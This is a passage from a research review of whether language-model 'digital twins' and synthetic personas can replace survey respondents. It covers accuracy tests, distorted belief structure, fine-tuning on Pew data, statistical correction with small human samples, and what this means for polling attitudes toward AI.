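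The 2023 limit also applies only to the twins. The three models are much newer, and their training text may include published findings from the panel, although only registered researchers can access the individual records.

The twins' answers came closest to the real distributions on questions about family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, since a prompt that gives someone's marital status and number of children already contains much of the answer to a question about family life. The twins did worst on leisure, personality and social life, where the answer depends on experience. They did better on questions with two options than on questions with many.

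Age, gender and type of household made little difference to accuracy, but the twins were less accurate for people with unusual opinions. When members mostly agreed on a question and the person usually gave common answers, one of the best twins scored about 0.75 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The score fell as questions became more divisive and people less typical. Predicting the most common answer for everybody would produce the same pattern, so these results show where twins are safe to use, but not that the twins captured anything about the individual.

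### Nineteen new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), from Columbia University, tested digital twins on new questions. The researchers started from a public data set of about 2,000 Americans who had each spent nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions, covering personality, reasoning, economic choices and 14 demographic facts. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of these people took part in 19 new studies, which the researchers registered in advance along with their 164 outcomes. The outcomes included willingness to share a particular news article and attitudes towards algorithms that screen job applicants. Several studies used previously unpublished material.

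OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then received each person's full record and the same questionnaire. That version dates from April 14, 2025, so its training text can't have included the answers.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy (1 = perfect) | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
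| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a share of the scale. On a seven-point question, the full twins' predictions were off by about 1.5 points on average, and predictions from the prompt with no personal information were off by about 1.6. Predictions based on the 500 answers were not detectably more accurate than those based on the 14 demographic facts.

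The correlation measures something else, namely whether the people whose twins gave higher answers also gave higher answers themselves. Here the full record did help, but 0.2 is low. It means that the twins accounted for about 4 percent of the variation between people, and three quarters of the correlation was already there with demographics alone. (The prompt without personal information probably scored above zero because participants saw different versions of some questions, and the model responded to those differences.)

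Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. Nearly everyone gives high answers to some questions, so a model can score well on that measure without any information about the individual. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question, which is the relevant measure for telling people apart.

The twins also predicted averages poorly. Their average answer to a question missed the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten real people would be about as accurate.

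They describe five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins' answers differed too little from one another.
- Stereotyping, meaning that a twin leaned towards the answers typical of the person's demographic group.
- Representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
- Ideological bias. Twins trusted other people more than their humans did, accepted hiring algorithms more readily and thought targeted advertising less intrusive. Told where an idea came from, people marked down ideas from AI and the twins marked down ideas from people.
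- Hyper-rationality. Twins gave correct answers to factual questions and made more rational choices than people do, much as the simulated residents of Baltimore were familiar with every neighborhood.

Park and colleagues ran similar tests in their revision. Their demographic twins had the individuation problem, agreeing with a twin built from no information 75 percent of the time and with the real person only 61 percent. Twins built from both the interview and the survey answers agreed with the real person 73 percent of the time and with the no-information twin 64 percent. These twins also stereotyped less, but they were no less hyper-rational and still predicted experimental effects about five times too large.

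The two groups disagree about how much rich information helps, most likely because Park's twins faced questions closer to the information they were given. Park's twins had GSS answers or a life story and answered GSS questions, while the Columbia twins had results from personality and reasoning tests and answered questions on hiring software and book chapters. People build twins to answer new questions, so the Columbia result is the better guide to what a buyer would get.

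Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports a similar conclusion from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research. Prolific's researchers tested personas with anything from no information to full interview transcripts on a survey of 996 Americans, and recommended using simulation only for exploration.

### How much there was to predict

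The twins' correlation of 0.2 may be due as much to how hard people are to predict as to the limits of language models. Peng and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on some participants' full records and real answers to each new question, then had the trees predict everyone else's answers. The trees needed about 180 real participants to match the twins' correlation, and even with 650 their correlation stayed below 0.29. A record of 500 answers evidently contains little information about whether someone will share a news story, whichever method is used to analyze it.

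The profiles in *Probable but Not Valid* were even less informative. The paper tested 14 decision models on 100 people from a Lithuanian workplace survey, giving the models 11 facts about each person, such as age, position and the size of the organization. All 14 predicted the person's answers less accurately than a forecast based on how often the other respondents had chosen each option. A regression trained on real answers from the other 163 employees improved on those frequencies by 1.0 percent, so the profiles contained almost no information that could help predict the answers.

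*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) simulated 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, using each person's real traits and personal values. These explained 19.2 percent of the variation in real answers to 15 attitude questions. Predicting the exact average answer for each person's profile would therefore give a correlation of √0.192, or 0.44, with the real answers, which is the limit for forecasts based on those profiles. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated with the real ones at 0.28 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.26.

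Those figures follow almost entirely from how well the models guessed the typical answer. Gemini's answers correlated with it at 0.59, and 0.59 × 0.44 is 0.26, close to the 0.28 observed. The model imitated fairly well what people with a given profile tend to say, but individuals often answer differently.

Answers from repeated runs of the same prompt varied only 12 percent as much as answers from real people with the same profile, so rerunning the prompt doesn't reproduce the differences between individuals.

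### Beliefs that fit together too well

When a model works out every answer from the same few traits, its answers agree with one another more than a real person's do. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 language models with the 2024 GSS on 52 attitudes. It examined what political scientists call constraint, which is how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. One way to measure constraint is to find the single scale, often something like left to right, that best summarizes everyone's answers, and calculate how much of the variation it captures.

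The simulated people's opinions had substantially higher constraint than real people's, meaning they were more closely correlated with one another. Holding the persona's traits fixed reduced constraint far more for the models than for the public, which suggests that the traits were the source of the difference. The simulations also missed the weaker patterns of opinion that cut across the main one. For instance, they would probably include too few voters who want both higher taxes and stricter abortion laws.

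Park and colleagues measured the same thing on their own participants, which shows how much a richer persona helps.

| GSS answers | Real people | Twins from demographic facts | Twins from interview and survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two answers | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Variation captured by one scale (%) | 14 | 43 | 24 |
| Average correlation between an answer and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

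The interview and survey answers removed about 60 percent of the excess, but the rest is still large. In Europe, Suchecki and Florès found that real answers to their 15 questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, while simulated answers varied along about five. Personal values influenced the simulated answers much more than the real ones, and the model usually relied on whichever trait was closest in meaning to the question. When they removed that trait from the prompt, the next closest took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

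This error doesn't show up in toplines. Suppose half the public supports one policy and half supports another. The share supporting both is 0.25 + 0.25*r*, where *r* is the correlation between the two answers. At the real average correlation of 0.12, 28 percent of people support both. At the demographic twins' 0.36, 34 percent do. Both toplines are 50 percent in either case, but the simulated public is more neatly divided into camps.

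Market researchers who sort customers into types would run into the same problem. Jia and colleagues grouped the Dutch panel members by their real answers and then by their twins' answers, and scored how well the two groupings agreed on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. On the core questions, the score was zero in nine of the twelve combinations of model and design, and the highest score was 0.13.

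## Correcting a simulated poll with a small human sample

Researchers can use real answers to improve a simulated poll in two ways. They can train the model on old surveys before asking it a new question, or interview a few people on the new question and use their answers to correct the simulated total. Old surveys cost almost nothing, but only the correction based on new interviews has a mathematical guarantee.

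### Training on old surveys

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, collected 3,229 questions that Pew Research Center had asked its panel and calculated how 22 groups, such as Southerners, conservatives and Muslims, had answered each one. They then trained a language model to take a group and a question and give each answer a probability close to the share of the group that had chosen it.

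Training on the whole distribution of each group's answers mattered. When Suh and colleagues trained one model on only the most common answer in each group, it did hardly better on new questions than it had without this training.

They tested four open models on about 500 other Pew questions and on 133 questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, which a different organization runs. The table gives the earth-mover's distance (0 is a perfect match) between the real answers and those of Llama 3 70B, the best of the four models.

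| Source of the answers | Other Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3, best prompt, no training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 after training | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| A second sample of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Suh and colleagues report an improvement of 32 to 46 percent on the Pew questions, although their published averages give 32 to 40 percent. On the General Social Survey, the improvement was about 40 percent. The trained model's answers were still about three times as far from the public's as those of a second sample of real people would be.

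Adding more training questions would improve accuracy only slowly. A quarter of the questions produced about three quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as many questions would lower the error of one of the smaller models from 0.096 to 0.07. That would take about 80,000 questions, and at the rate Pew asked the first 3,229, it would need more than sixty years to ask the rest.

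The training helped all 22 groups by similar amounts, and it helped age groups that the training data left out. Small religious groups remained the hardest to predict. Llama 3's distance was 0.157 for Hindus and 0.144 for Muslims, compared with 0.079 for Democrats. Some of that difference is noise, because Pew's panel has few Hindus or Muslims.

These tests are all backtests, because the newest Pew questions in the training set date from 2023 and every test question is older.

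In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on the same Pew questions, then tested them by simulating answers to two newer ones. One question asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents' at the same age. On a scale of 1 to 6, the real average answer was 3.16, and the trained models were off by 45 percent, or about 1.4 steps. An even split across the six answers would have given an average of 3.5, which is off by 11 percent. On the other question, about whether Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of their decisions, the models were off by 33 percent.

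Two questions and three small models are weak evidence, but other newer tests support the same conclusion. Fine-tuning didn't fix the Baltimore simulation's predictions of variance, and the model that Imam adapted for European surveys did worse than reusing each group's last published gap.

### Subtracting the miss

The second repair, called rectification, starts with an ordinary simulated poll of *N* personas. The researcher then interviews *n* randomly chosen people, simulates those same people from their traits, and compares the two sets of answers. If *f* is a simulated answer and *y* a human one, the corrected estimate is

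estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *fⱼ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*yᵢ* − *fᵢ*)

The first term is the simulated poll. The second is the average of human minus simulated answers among the people interviewed.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many possible samples. If the simulation overstates support by 30 points across the public, it will also overstate it by 30 points, on average, for a random sample of the public. The second term is then −30 on average and cancels the error, whatever the error's size or cause. The personas must represent the same population as the interviews, and the model must not have trained on the interviewees' answers. If it had, it would fit those people unusually well, and the measured error would be too small.

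The method is older than language models. Survey statisticians call it the difference estimator, as Wei and Zhu (2026) note in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, and machine-learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference.

Being right on average doesn't make one estimate precise. The variance is

Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *f*)/*n*

Simulated answers cost almost nothing, so *N* can be large enough to make the first part negligible. The remaining part depends on how much the simulation's errors vary from person to person.

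### An example with 100 interviews

Suppose that 10,000 simulated adults answer a yes-or-no question about a new policy, and 78 percent support it. The pollster interviews 100 random people and simulates the same 100, with these results:

| | Person supports it | Person opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation has them in support | 44 | 36 |
| Simulation has them opposed | 6 | 14 |

The simulation predicts that 80 of the 100 people are in support, but they actually split 50–50. It overestimates support by 30 points, so subtracting 30 from the simulated poll's 78 percent gives a corrected estimate of 48 percent.

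The 100 interviews alone would have given an estimate of 50 percent, with a typical error of 5.0 points. For the corrected estimate, the human answer minus the simulated answer is −1 for 36 people, +1 for 6 and 0 for the other 58. The variance of those differences is 0.42 − 0.30², or 0.33, which makes the typical error 5.7 points. The pollster would have got a more precise estimate by using only the interviews.

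### How much the simulation adds

The solution is to give the simulation less weight. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply the simulated answers by a number λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *yᵢ* + λ [(1/*N*) Σ *fⱼ* − (1/*n*) Σ *fᵢ*]

At λ = 0 this is the human average, and at λ = 1 it is the full correction. With a very large *N*, the variance is Var(*y* − λ*f*)/*n*, and

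Var(*y* − λ*f*) = Var(*y*) − 2λ Cov(*y*, *f*) + λ² Var(*f*)

Var(*y* − λ*f*) is smallest when λ = Cov(*y*, *f*)/Var(*f*). At that value, it equals Var(*y*) − Cov(*y*, *f*)²/Var(*f*), or Var(*y*)(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between people's answers and their simulated ones. The corrected estimate is therefore as precise as a plain poll of *n*/(1 − *r*²) people.

In the example, the covariance is 0.44 − 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.04 and the variance of the simulated answers is 0.16, so λ is 0.25 and *r* is 0.20. The estimate becomes 50 + 0.25 × (78 − 80) = 49.5 percent, with a typical error of 4.9 points instead of 5.0.

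| Correlation between people and their simulations | Extra interviews the simulation is worth (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.30 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 33 |
| 0.70 | 96 |
| 0.90 | 426 |

Columbia's digital twins achieved a correlation of 0.20 on new questions. So a pollster who interviews 100 people and adds a simulation of that quality has the equivalent of 104 interviews.

Correlations above 0.70 do occur on questions where party determines the answer. GPT-3's simulated votes for the 2020 election matched 89 percent of the real ones, which corresponds to a correlation of almost 0.8. But many pollsters already weight their samples by party or past vote, which probably gives them most of the same gain without a language model.

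*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) points out that a simulation that gives everybody the same answer adds nothing, even if that answer is the public's average. A simulation that rates everyone exactly one step too high on a scale would be perfect, because the correction removes the extra step. Too little variation in the simulated answers therefore does more harm here than bias does. Ye and Yoganarasimhan found that the best weight for the simulated answers was zero for 26 of 68 questions from a digital-twin data set and for 40 of 133 questions in the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. Across all questions, correction reduced the squared error by 3.6 percent in the first set and 1.5 percent in the second.

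The researchers improved the method further by interviewing more people on the questions where the simulation was least informative. Correcting the simulation and reallocating interviews together cut squared error by 11.4 and 10.5 percent, compared with interviewing equal numbers of people per question. Since correction barely reduced the variance on most questions, much of the gain probably came from interviewing more people on questions where opinion is divided. A pollster could identify those questions from old surveys, without a simulation.

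Wei and Zhu compared language models directly with ordinary statistical methods by estimating 83 averages from two large American surveys, one on opinions and one on health. They used Census Bureau records of more than three million people as the large file. The best language models improved the estimates as much as 2.6 to 2.8 percent more interviews would have. Standard machine-learning models trained on earlier waves of the surveys improved them as much as 7.5 percent more interviews would have on opinions and 12.2 percent more on health.

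Language models have an advantage when there are no earlier answers to a question to train on. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated with real answers at 0.44 with no training examples, about as well as a standard model did after training on 1,000 people. However, health is much easier to predict from age and income than most opinions are.

Even a 4 percent gain is slightly optimistic for 100 interviews, because the pollster has to estimate λ from the same few people. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed answers, the simulation helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is about 0.10 for 100 interviews. At a correlation of 0.20, their formula reduces the gain from 4 percent to 3. They also show that the usual margin of error is too narrow when the pollster uses the same interviews to set λ and produce the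 estimate. In one test with 20 human-checked cases, 95 percent intervals contained the truth 87 percent of the time.

### What 100 interviews did in practice

Krsteski and colleagues tested the whole procedure on the two Pew questions and on a federal nutrition survey in which about 8,500 people reported everything they had eaten in a day. They scored each method by its relative error in the average answer, not its error in percentage points. A 5 percent error, for example, means an average of 1,854 calories instead of 1,766.

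Without rectification, the four ways of simulating people missed by 35 to 86 percent on average. After rectification with 100 human answers and the best weight, they missed by 2.8 to 5.4 percent.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the human answers. On the calorie question, the uncorrected estimates from different models and prompts were off by 3 to 360 percent. After correction, all of them were off by 3.3 to 4.1 percent, so the choice of simulation hardly mattered. The average weight on the simulated answers was 0.15 for that question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. On average, adding the simulations improved accuracy as much as 1 to 7 percent more interviews would have, and the largest gain was 14 percent, on calories. A 7 percent gain reduces the typical error by only about 3 percent, for example from 4.0 to 3.9. With the full correction instead of the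 best weight, 100 interviews plus the simulations were only as accurate as 57 to 68 interviews alone.

Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between training the model and correcting it, since the same answers can't be used for both. On the nutrition survey, the error was lowest when 200 answers went to training and 800 to correction. It averaged about 1.2 percent when 200 or fewer went to training and 3.0 percent when 600 or more did. Training on more answers made the simulation more useful per remaining interview, but only by about 1 percent, which didn't make up for having hundreds fewer interviews for correction. None of the splits they describe skipped training, so the experiment doesn't show that training on even 200 answers was better than using all 1,000 for correction.

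### What the correction leaves alone

Rectification corrects one estimate but does not change the simulated respondents. If a client asks them a follow-up question, correcting their new answers requires new interviews with real people.

Another method adjusts the simulated answers themselves until their totals match a real survey. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, did this for the whole public and separately for each party. Even after the totals matched, opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were 1.5 times as strongly correlated in one model as among real people, and 2.4 times in another. Giving each persona its own stable departures from the party line reduced this excess correlation but did not remove it.

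Subgroups are the main practical difficulty. In the nutrition survey, a single correction for everybody reduced the error for men from 13.9 to 8.7 percent but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. A single correction moves every group's estimate in the same direction, so it makes the estimate worse for any group the simulation already had about right. Correcting each group separately requires interviews with that group. If a group makes up a tenth of the public, 100 random interviews include about ten of its members, and a sample that small is typically off by 16 points when the group is evenly split. For a group that makes up 1 percent, finding 100 members at random would take about 10,000 interviews. Simulations are also least accurate for rare groups, which therefore need correction most.

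The guarantee also depends on a random sample, which pollsters rarely get. If the people who agree to talk differ from the public, the full correction works only when the simulation is off by the same amount for them as for everyone else. If the simulation gets a low weight, the estimate is mostly the human average and has mostly the same errors. Polls of the 14 Senate races in September 2026 were 3.8 points too Republican, and correcting a simulation with those polls would have moved it towards the same error. Wei and Zhu use a version with survey weights, which helps if the weights are right, but they warn that the method doesn't itself correct for people who refuse or whom the survey can't reach.

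Public opinion also changes over time. Interviews from September can correct a simulation of opinion in September, but a forecast for November needs either new interviews or the assumption that the simulation's error will stay the same. Past results give little reason to assume this, at least when the model changes too. GPT-4o's best simulation of the 2024 election overstated Harris's vote share by 3 points, and her margin over Trump by about 6. Subtracting the same 6 points from the Democratic margins in GPT-6-sol's forecast of the 2026 Senate races would have roughly doubled its Republican bias, from 5.7 points to almost 12.

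## What this implies for measuring public attitudes toward AI

Pew Research Center asks its best-known question about AI roughly once a year, and a lot happens in AI between surveys. Simulated polls take an afternoon and could fill the gaps. However, only a handful of studies have compared simulated with real answers to questions about AI, and most cover just one or two questions.

### The direct tests

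In Verasight's December 2025 survey, GPT-5.2 answered as each of 2,000 real adults. One question was whether workers who are good with AI face less risk of losing their jobs. Morris and Leff report that the simulation missed by an average of 29 points on this question, twice its average over all 52 questions. If the question had the usual five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the simulation gave about 73 percent of the public the wrong answer. Splitting people evenly across the five would have been more accurate unless more than 92 percent of real people had given the same answer.

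An average error doesn't show whether the model overestimated or underestimated agreement. Career advice often claims that AI won't take your job but somebody who uses AI will, and a model trained on a lot of it might have had nearly every persona agree. Or the model might have disagreed too often. People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which is called *acquiescence bias*, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to answer "no", whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. Pew mostly avoids this problem in its questions about AI by offering both sides as answers and rotating their order.

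Researchers at NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, put an open question to people and language models: "In your own words, what does AI mean to you?" *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans*, by Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner, compares about 1,000 answers from NORC's panel with answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and several other models of that generation. The researchers hoped that models could help draft open questions, which works only if the models' answers resemble people's, but they concluded that the models don't respond like people.

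Real answers to open-ended questions are short and varied. In February 2026, Pew asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 percent, while 8 percent named robots or science fiction and 4 percent only expressed a negative view of AI. Another 8 percent left the box blank, which a simulated respondent would be unlikely to do.

More worryingly, the digital twins at Columbia University got the direction of an experiment's effect wrong, although simulations usually get it right. Peng and colleagues found that the twins were more willing to accept hiring algorithms than the people they simulated. The twins also rated ideas from people lower, while the people rated ideas from AI lower. A company that used the twins to decide whether to label its products as made by AI would have got the wrong advice.

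The people in that experiment behaved like the wider public. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) describes a Pew survey that asked 5,023 adults about seven situations, such as liking a painting and then learning that AI made it. In all seven, more people said the discovery would worsen their view than said it would improve it, though many said it would make no difference.

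*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) examines why simulated answers about automated vehicles resemble real ones. It compares three language models with two simple baselines that use only how similar the questions are in meaning. For example, someone who would ride in a driverless taxi would probably ride in a driverless bus, and a program can tell from the wording that the two questions are close. Each method received between 20 and 80 percent of the human answers and had to fill in the rest, so the study tests whether they can complete a real survey, not whether they can replace one. Any simulation of attitudes to AI should have to beat this kind of baseline, because surveys on the subject contain many near-duplicate questions.

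### What a simulation would have to reproduce

In June 2026, Pew surveyed 3,488 people from its panel of randomly recruited adults. It found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent were equally concerned and excited. In 2021, 37 percent were more concerned, 18 percent were more excited, and 45 percent felt both equally, though the wording was a little different that year (Pew Research Center, 2026). Almost all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

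The total has barely changed since then, but the percentages for individual age groups have. The table gives the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
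| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |
| All adults | 37 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |

National concern about AI was 52 percent in both 2023 and 2026, but over that period it rose 13 points among people under 30 and fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. In every survey through 2025, each age group was more concerned than the one below it, as most writing about age and technology would suggest. By 2026, the youngest adults were more concerned than people in their fifties. A simulation could therefore match the national figure exactly and still rank the age groups in the wrong order.

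Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI in June 2025. Pew's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Republicans had been the more concerned party in earlier surveys.

Many people have no opinion about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults a longer list of questions in February and offered "not sure" as an answer to several. The table adds the jobs question from June 2026 and a question about control from Pew Research Center (2025).

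| Question | Most common answer (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at which AI is advancing | Too quickly, 63 | 16 |
| Effect on society over 20 years | Equally positive and negative, 31 | 13 |
| Effect on you personally over 20 years | Equally positive and negative, 27 | 19 |
| Security of your personal information | Less secure, 71 | 16 |
| Number of jobs in the U.S. over 20 years | Fewer, 71 | 14 |
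| Control over how AI is used in your life | Would like more, 61 | 21 |

In Verasight's first test, the simulated respondents almost never answered "don't know". If a simulation never answered "not sure" on these questions, it would give the wrong answer for at least the percentage of the public shown in the last column.

Pew's surveys have errors of their own. The margin of error in February was 1.6 points, but Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, put the cumulative response rate at 3 percent, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Weighting corrects for some of this nonresponse. But if people who never answer Pew's letters feel differently about AI from those who do, a simulation that matched Pew perfectly would have the same error.

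The choice of survey used to check a simulation matters especially for attitudes toward AI, because AI programs can take surveys too. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, could earn $30,000 a month from online panels that anybody can join, but only about $22 a month from Pew's invitation-only panel. If enough bots answer a poll about AI, the poll partly measures what language models say about AI, and a simulation built on the same models would look very accurate.

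### How AI compares with the subjects that simulations handled well

Simulated polls did best on questions that pollsters ask constantly and that divide the parties, such as approval of Donald Trump. The question about concern and excitement partly meets the first condition, since Pew has asked it six times and newspapers have reported every result. A model could probably produce a figure near 50 percent from its training data, so a good score on this question would be weak evidence that it can predict opinions that haven't been polled.

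It fails the second condition. If half of one party and 51 percent of the other are mostly concerned, the correlation between party and answer is about 0.01. Simulations of American voters got most of their accuracy from party, ideology and past vote, which predict presidential approval well. On AI, knowing a persona's party barely helps the model predict the answer. A model that predicts a partisan split on AI, because the parties disagree about most things in the news, will produce a false gap.

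The Baltimore simulation had the same difficulty. Its worst score was for the differences between conservatives and liberals, on everyday questions where the two groups hardly differed. Bafna and colleagues later fine-tuned the model on answers to earlier surveys. This raised the score from 0.08 to 0.54 when they used the 2024 survey but only to 0.11 when they used the 2025 one, so nobody could tell in advance which version to trust.

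Simulations are also weak on questions about what people have noticed, which are common in surveys about AI. In February 2026, 48 percent of adults had heard "a lot" about AI, up from 26 percent in December 2022, and another 48 percent had heard only a little. About half of adults never use a chatbot, and 10 percent aren't sure whether they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Simulated residents of Baltimore were familiar with nearly every neighborhood in the city. Language models are trained on far more text about language models than about Baltimore, so they will probably also overstate how familiar people are with AI and do poorly at simulating someone who doesn't know whether they have seen an AI summary.

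The remaining difficulty is that public opinion can change faster than a model's training text. Concern about AI among people under 30 rose by 8 points in the year to June 2026. A model whose training text ended in 2025 would have reflected the earlier attitudes, and text about the rise would have reached it only after Pew had published the results.

### A worked example: "same as last wave"

A very simple alternative to simulating a poll about AI is to forecast that the next result will equal the last one. For the question on concern and excitement, this forecast's average error across the three answers would have been between 0.7 and 1.7 points in four of the five intervals between polls since 2021. In the other interval, from December 2022 to the summer of 2023, it would have been 9.7 points.

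The next table applies the same forecast to other questions Pew has repeated. It gives the percentage of the public that the forecast would have assigned to the wrong answer.

| Question | Period | Public misplaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned or excited | June 2025 to June 2026 | 2 |
| Confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | Aug. 2024 to Feb. 2026 | 2.5 |
| Confidence in the government to regulate AI | Aug. 2024 to Feb. 2026 | 5.5 |
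| More or fewer jobs | Aug. 2024 to June 2026 | 6.5 |
| Control over AI in your life | Aug. 2024 to June 2025 | 6.5 |
| Concerned or excited | Dec. 2022 to summer 2023 | 14.5 |

THESEUS, the elaborate simulation by Morris and colleagues, misplaced about 13 percent of the public on a typical question and 3 percent on the two most heavily polled questions, where it did best. So on a repeated question about AI, a simulation with the usual error would have been about twice as far off as the old poll result, even when opinion had moved quite a lot.

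It is doubtful that a simulation would have shown the 2023 jump, and a pollster doesn't know beforehand which year will bring one. The jump is still the best argument for simulating, because the old figure was badly out of date that summer and a simulation with a typical error would have been about as accurate.

A language model can't easily track changes in public opinion, because that requires a consistent method and up-to-date information. If researchers keep using the same model, its training text stays the same too. In 2024, for example, GPT-4o gave the same figure for Trump's favorability month after month. If they switch to a newer model, the answer may change because public opinion has changed or because the new model leans differently, and the output doesn't show which. When Morris and colleagues tried adding current news to the prompt, most answers got worse.

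Real polls can detect changes of this size fairly cheaply. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64 to 71 percent in two years, and 7 points is about the smallest difference that two random samples of 350 people would reliably detect. Smaller changes are hard to detect by any method. Concern rose from 50 to 52 percent in the latest year, which is within the margin of error on the difference between Pew's two surveys. Adding a simulation to a few hundred interviews would also help little, since a simulation as good as the Columbia twins makes 100 interviews about as informative as 104.

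### Do the models favor AI?

Language models simulating members of the public may be more favorable to AI than real people are. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by measuring each model's own view of AI and checking whether the people it simulates lean the same way.

The Columbia twins are the closest thing to evidence of a preference for AI. They were more accepting of hiring algorithms than the people they simulated, which could reflect general trustfulness, because they also trusted other people more. But trustfulness doesn't explain why they gave lower ratings to ideas that came from people, so some preference for AI seems likely in that experiment. The experiment used one model, GPT-4.1, and only a few of its 164 outcomes are relevant here.

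But when researchers had ChatGPT simulate a Dutch survey on payment apps, the simulated users worried about privacy more than real ones did. Payment apps aren't AI, but a model simply biased towards technology should have underestimated that worry. Perhaps models reproduce what people usually write about a subject, and people write much more about privacy scandals than about finding an app convenient.

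To test whether a model favors AI, a researcher could ask it the same questions about AI and about another new technology, such as gene editing. If the model's errors favored the technology only when it was AI, that would suggest a real preference. The researcher would also need to test models from several companies, since models share many of their errors, and to word questions in both directions, because a model that tends to answer "no" would look hostile to AI on one wording and friendly on the reverse.

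The Columbia data are public, so anyone can rerun the AI questions with newer models. But the answers have been online since 2025, so a 2026 model might score better because they were in its training text.

### Where simulation could help

Simulated respondents may have modest uses for people who write surveys about AI. In the preregistered Baltimore study, they predicted the average answer to a new question with a median error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 14 of 22 predictions were within 0.10. That is accurate enough to identify questions on which nearly everybody will agree.

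Surveys on AI offer many answers that almost nobody chooses. Only 2 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too slowly, and only 3 percent think it will make their personal information more secure. Someone choosing ten questions from a list of forty might well want to know in advance that almost nobody will choose "too slowly". A simulation would probably have predicted that at almost no cost. The survey writer should still look at each flagged question before cutting it, since the Baltimore simulation would have led a designer to drop the question on fear of deportation.

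Simulations are less suited to checking whether people understand a question, which survey researchers call cognitive pretesting. Bafna and colleagues distinguish this from choosing among candidate questions, and their study covers only the latter. Misunderstanding is a large part of the difficulty in measuring attitudes toward AI. In Pew's February survey, 83 percent of people with a thermostat said it didn't use AI and 4 percent weren't sure, but some of the 83 percent may not know how their thermostat works. A language model can interpret every term in the questionnaire, so its answers won't show where real respondents would be confused.

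Using simulations to predict the direction of group differences is riskier for attitudes toward AI than it was in Baltimore, where the simulation usually got the direction right. The parties hardly differ on concern about AI, so there is no clear direction to predict, and the old age pattern had broken down by 2026. For age, simulations may be most useful as a record of what most people would expect, which researchers could compare with real answers to see where the two differ.

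### Votes on data centers

Most surveys about AI have no official result to be checked against. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, a blog post on simulated polling, Recht (2026) argues that predicting a count of ballots is very different from estimating a "fuzzy psychological aggregate". A vote count exists independently of the poll, whereas the share of people who are "more concerned than excited" about AI depends on how the question is worded. Recht doesn't object to forecasting a vote count without interviewing anyone, but he has doubts about using models to measure opinion.

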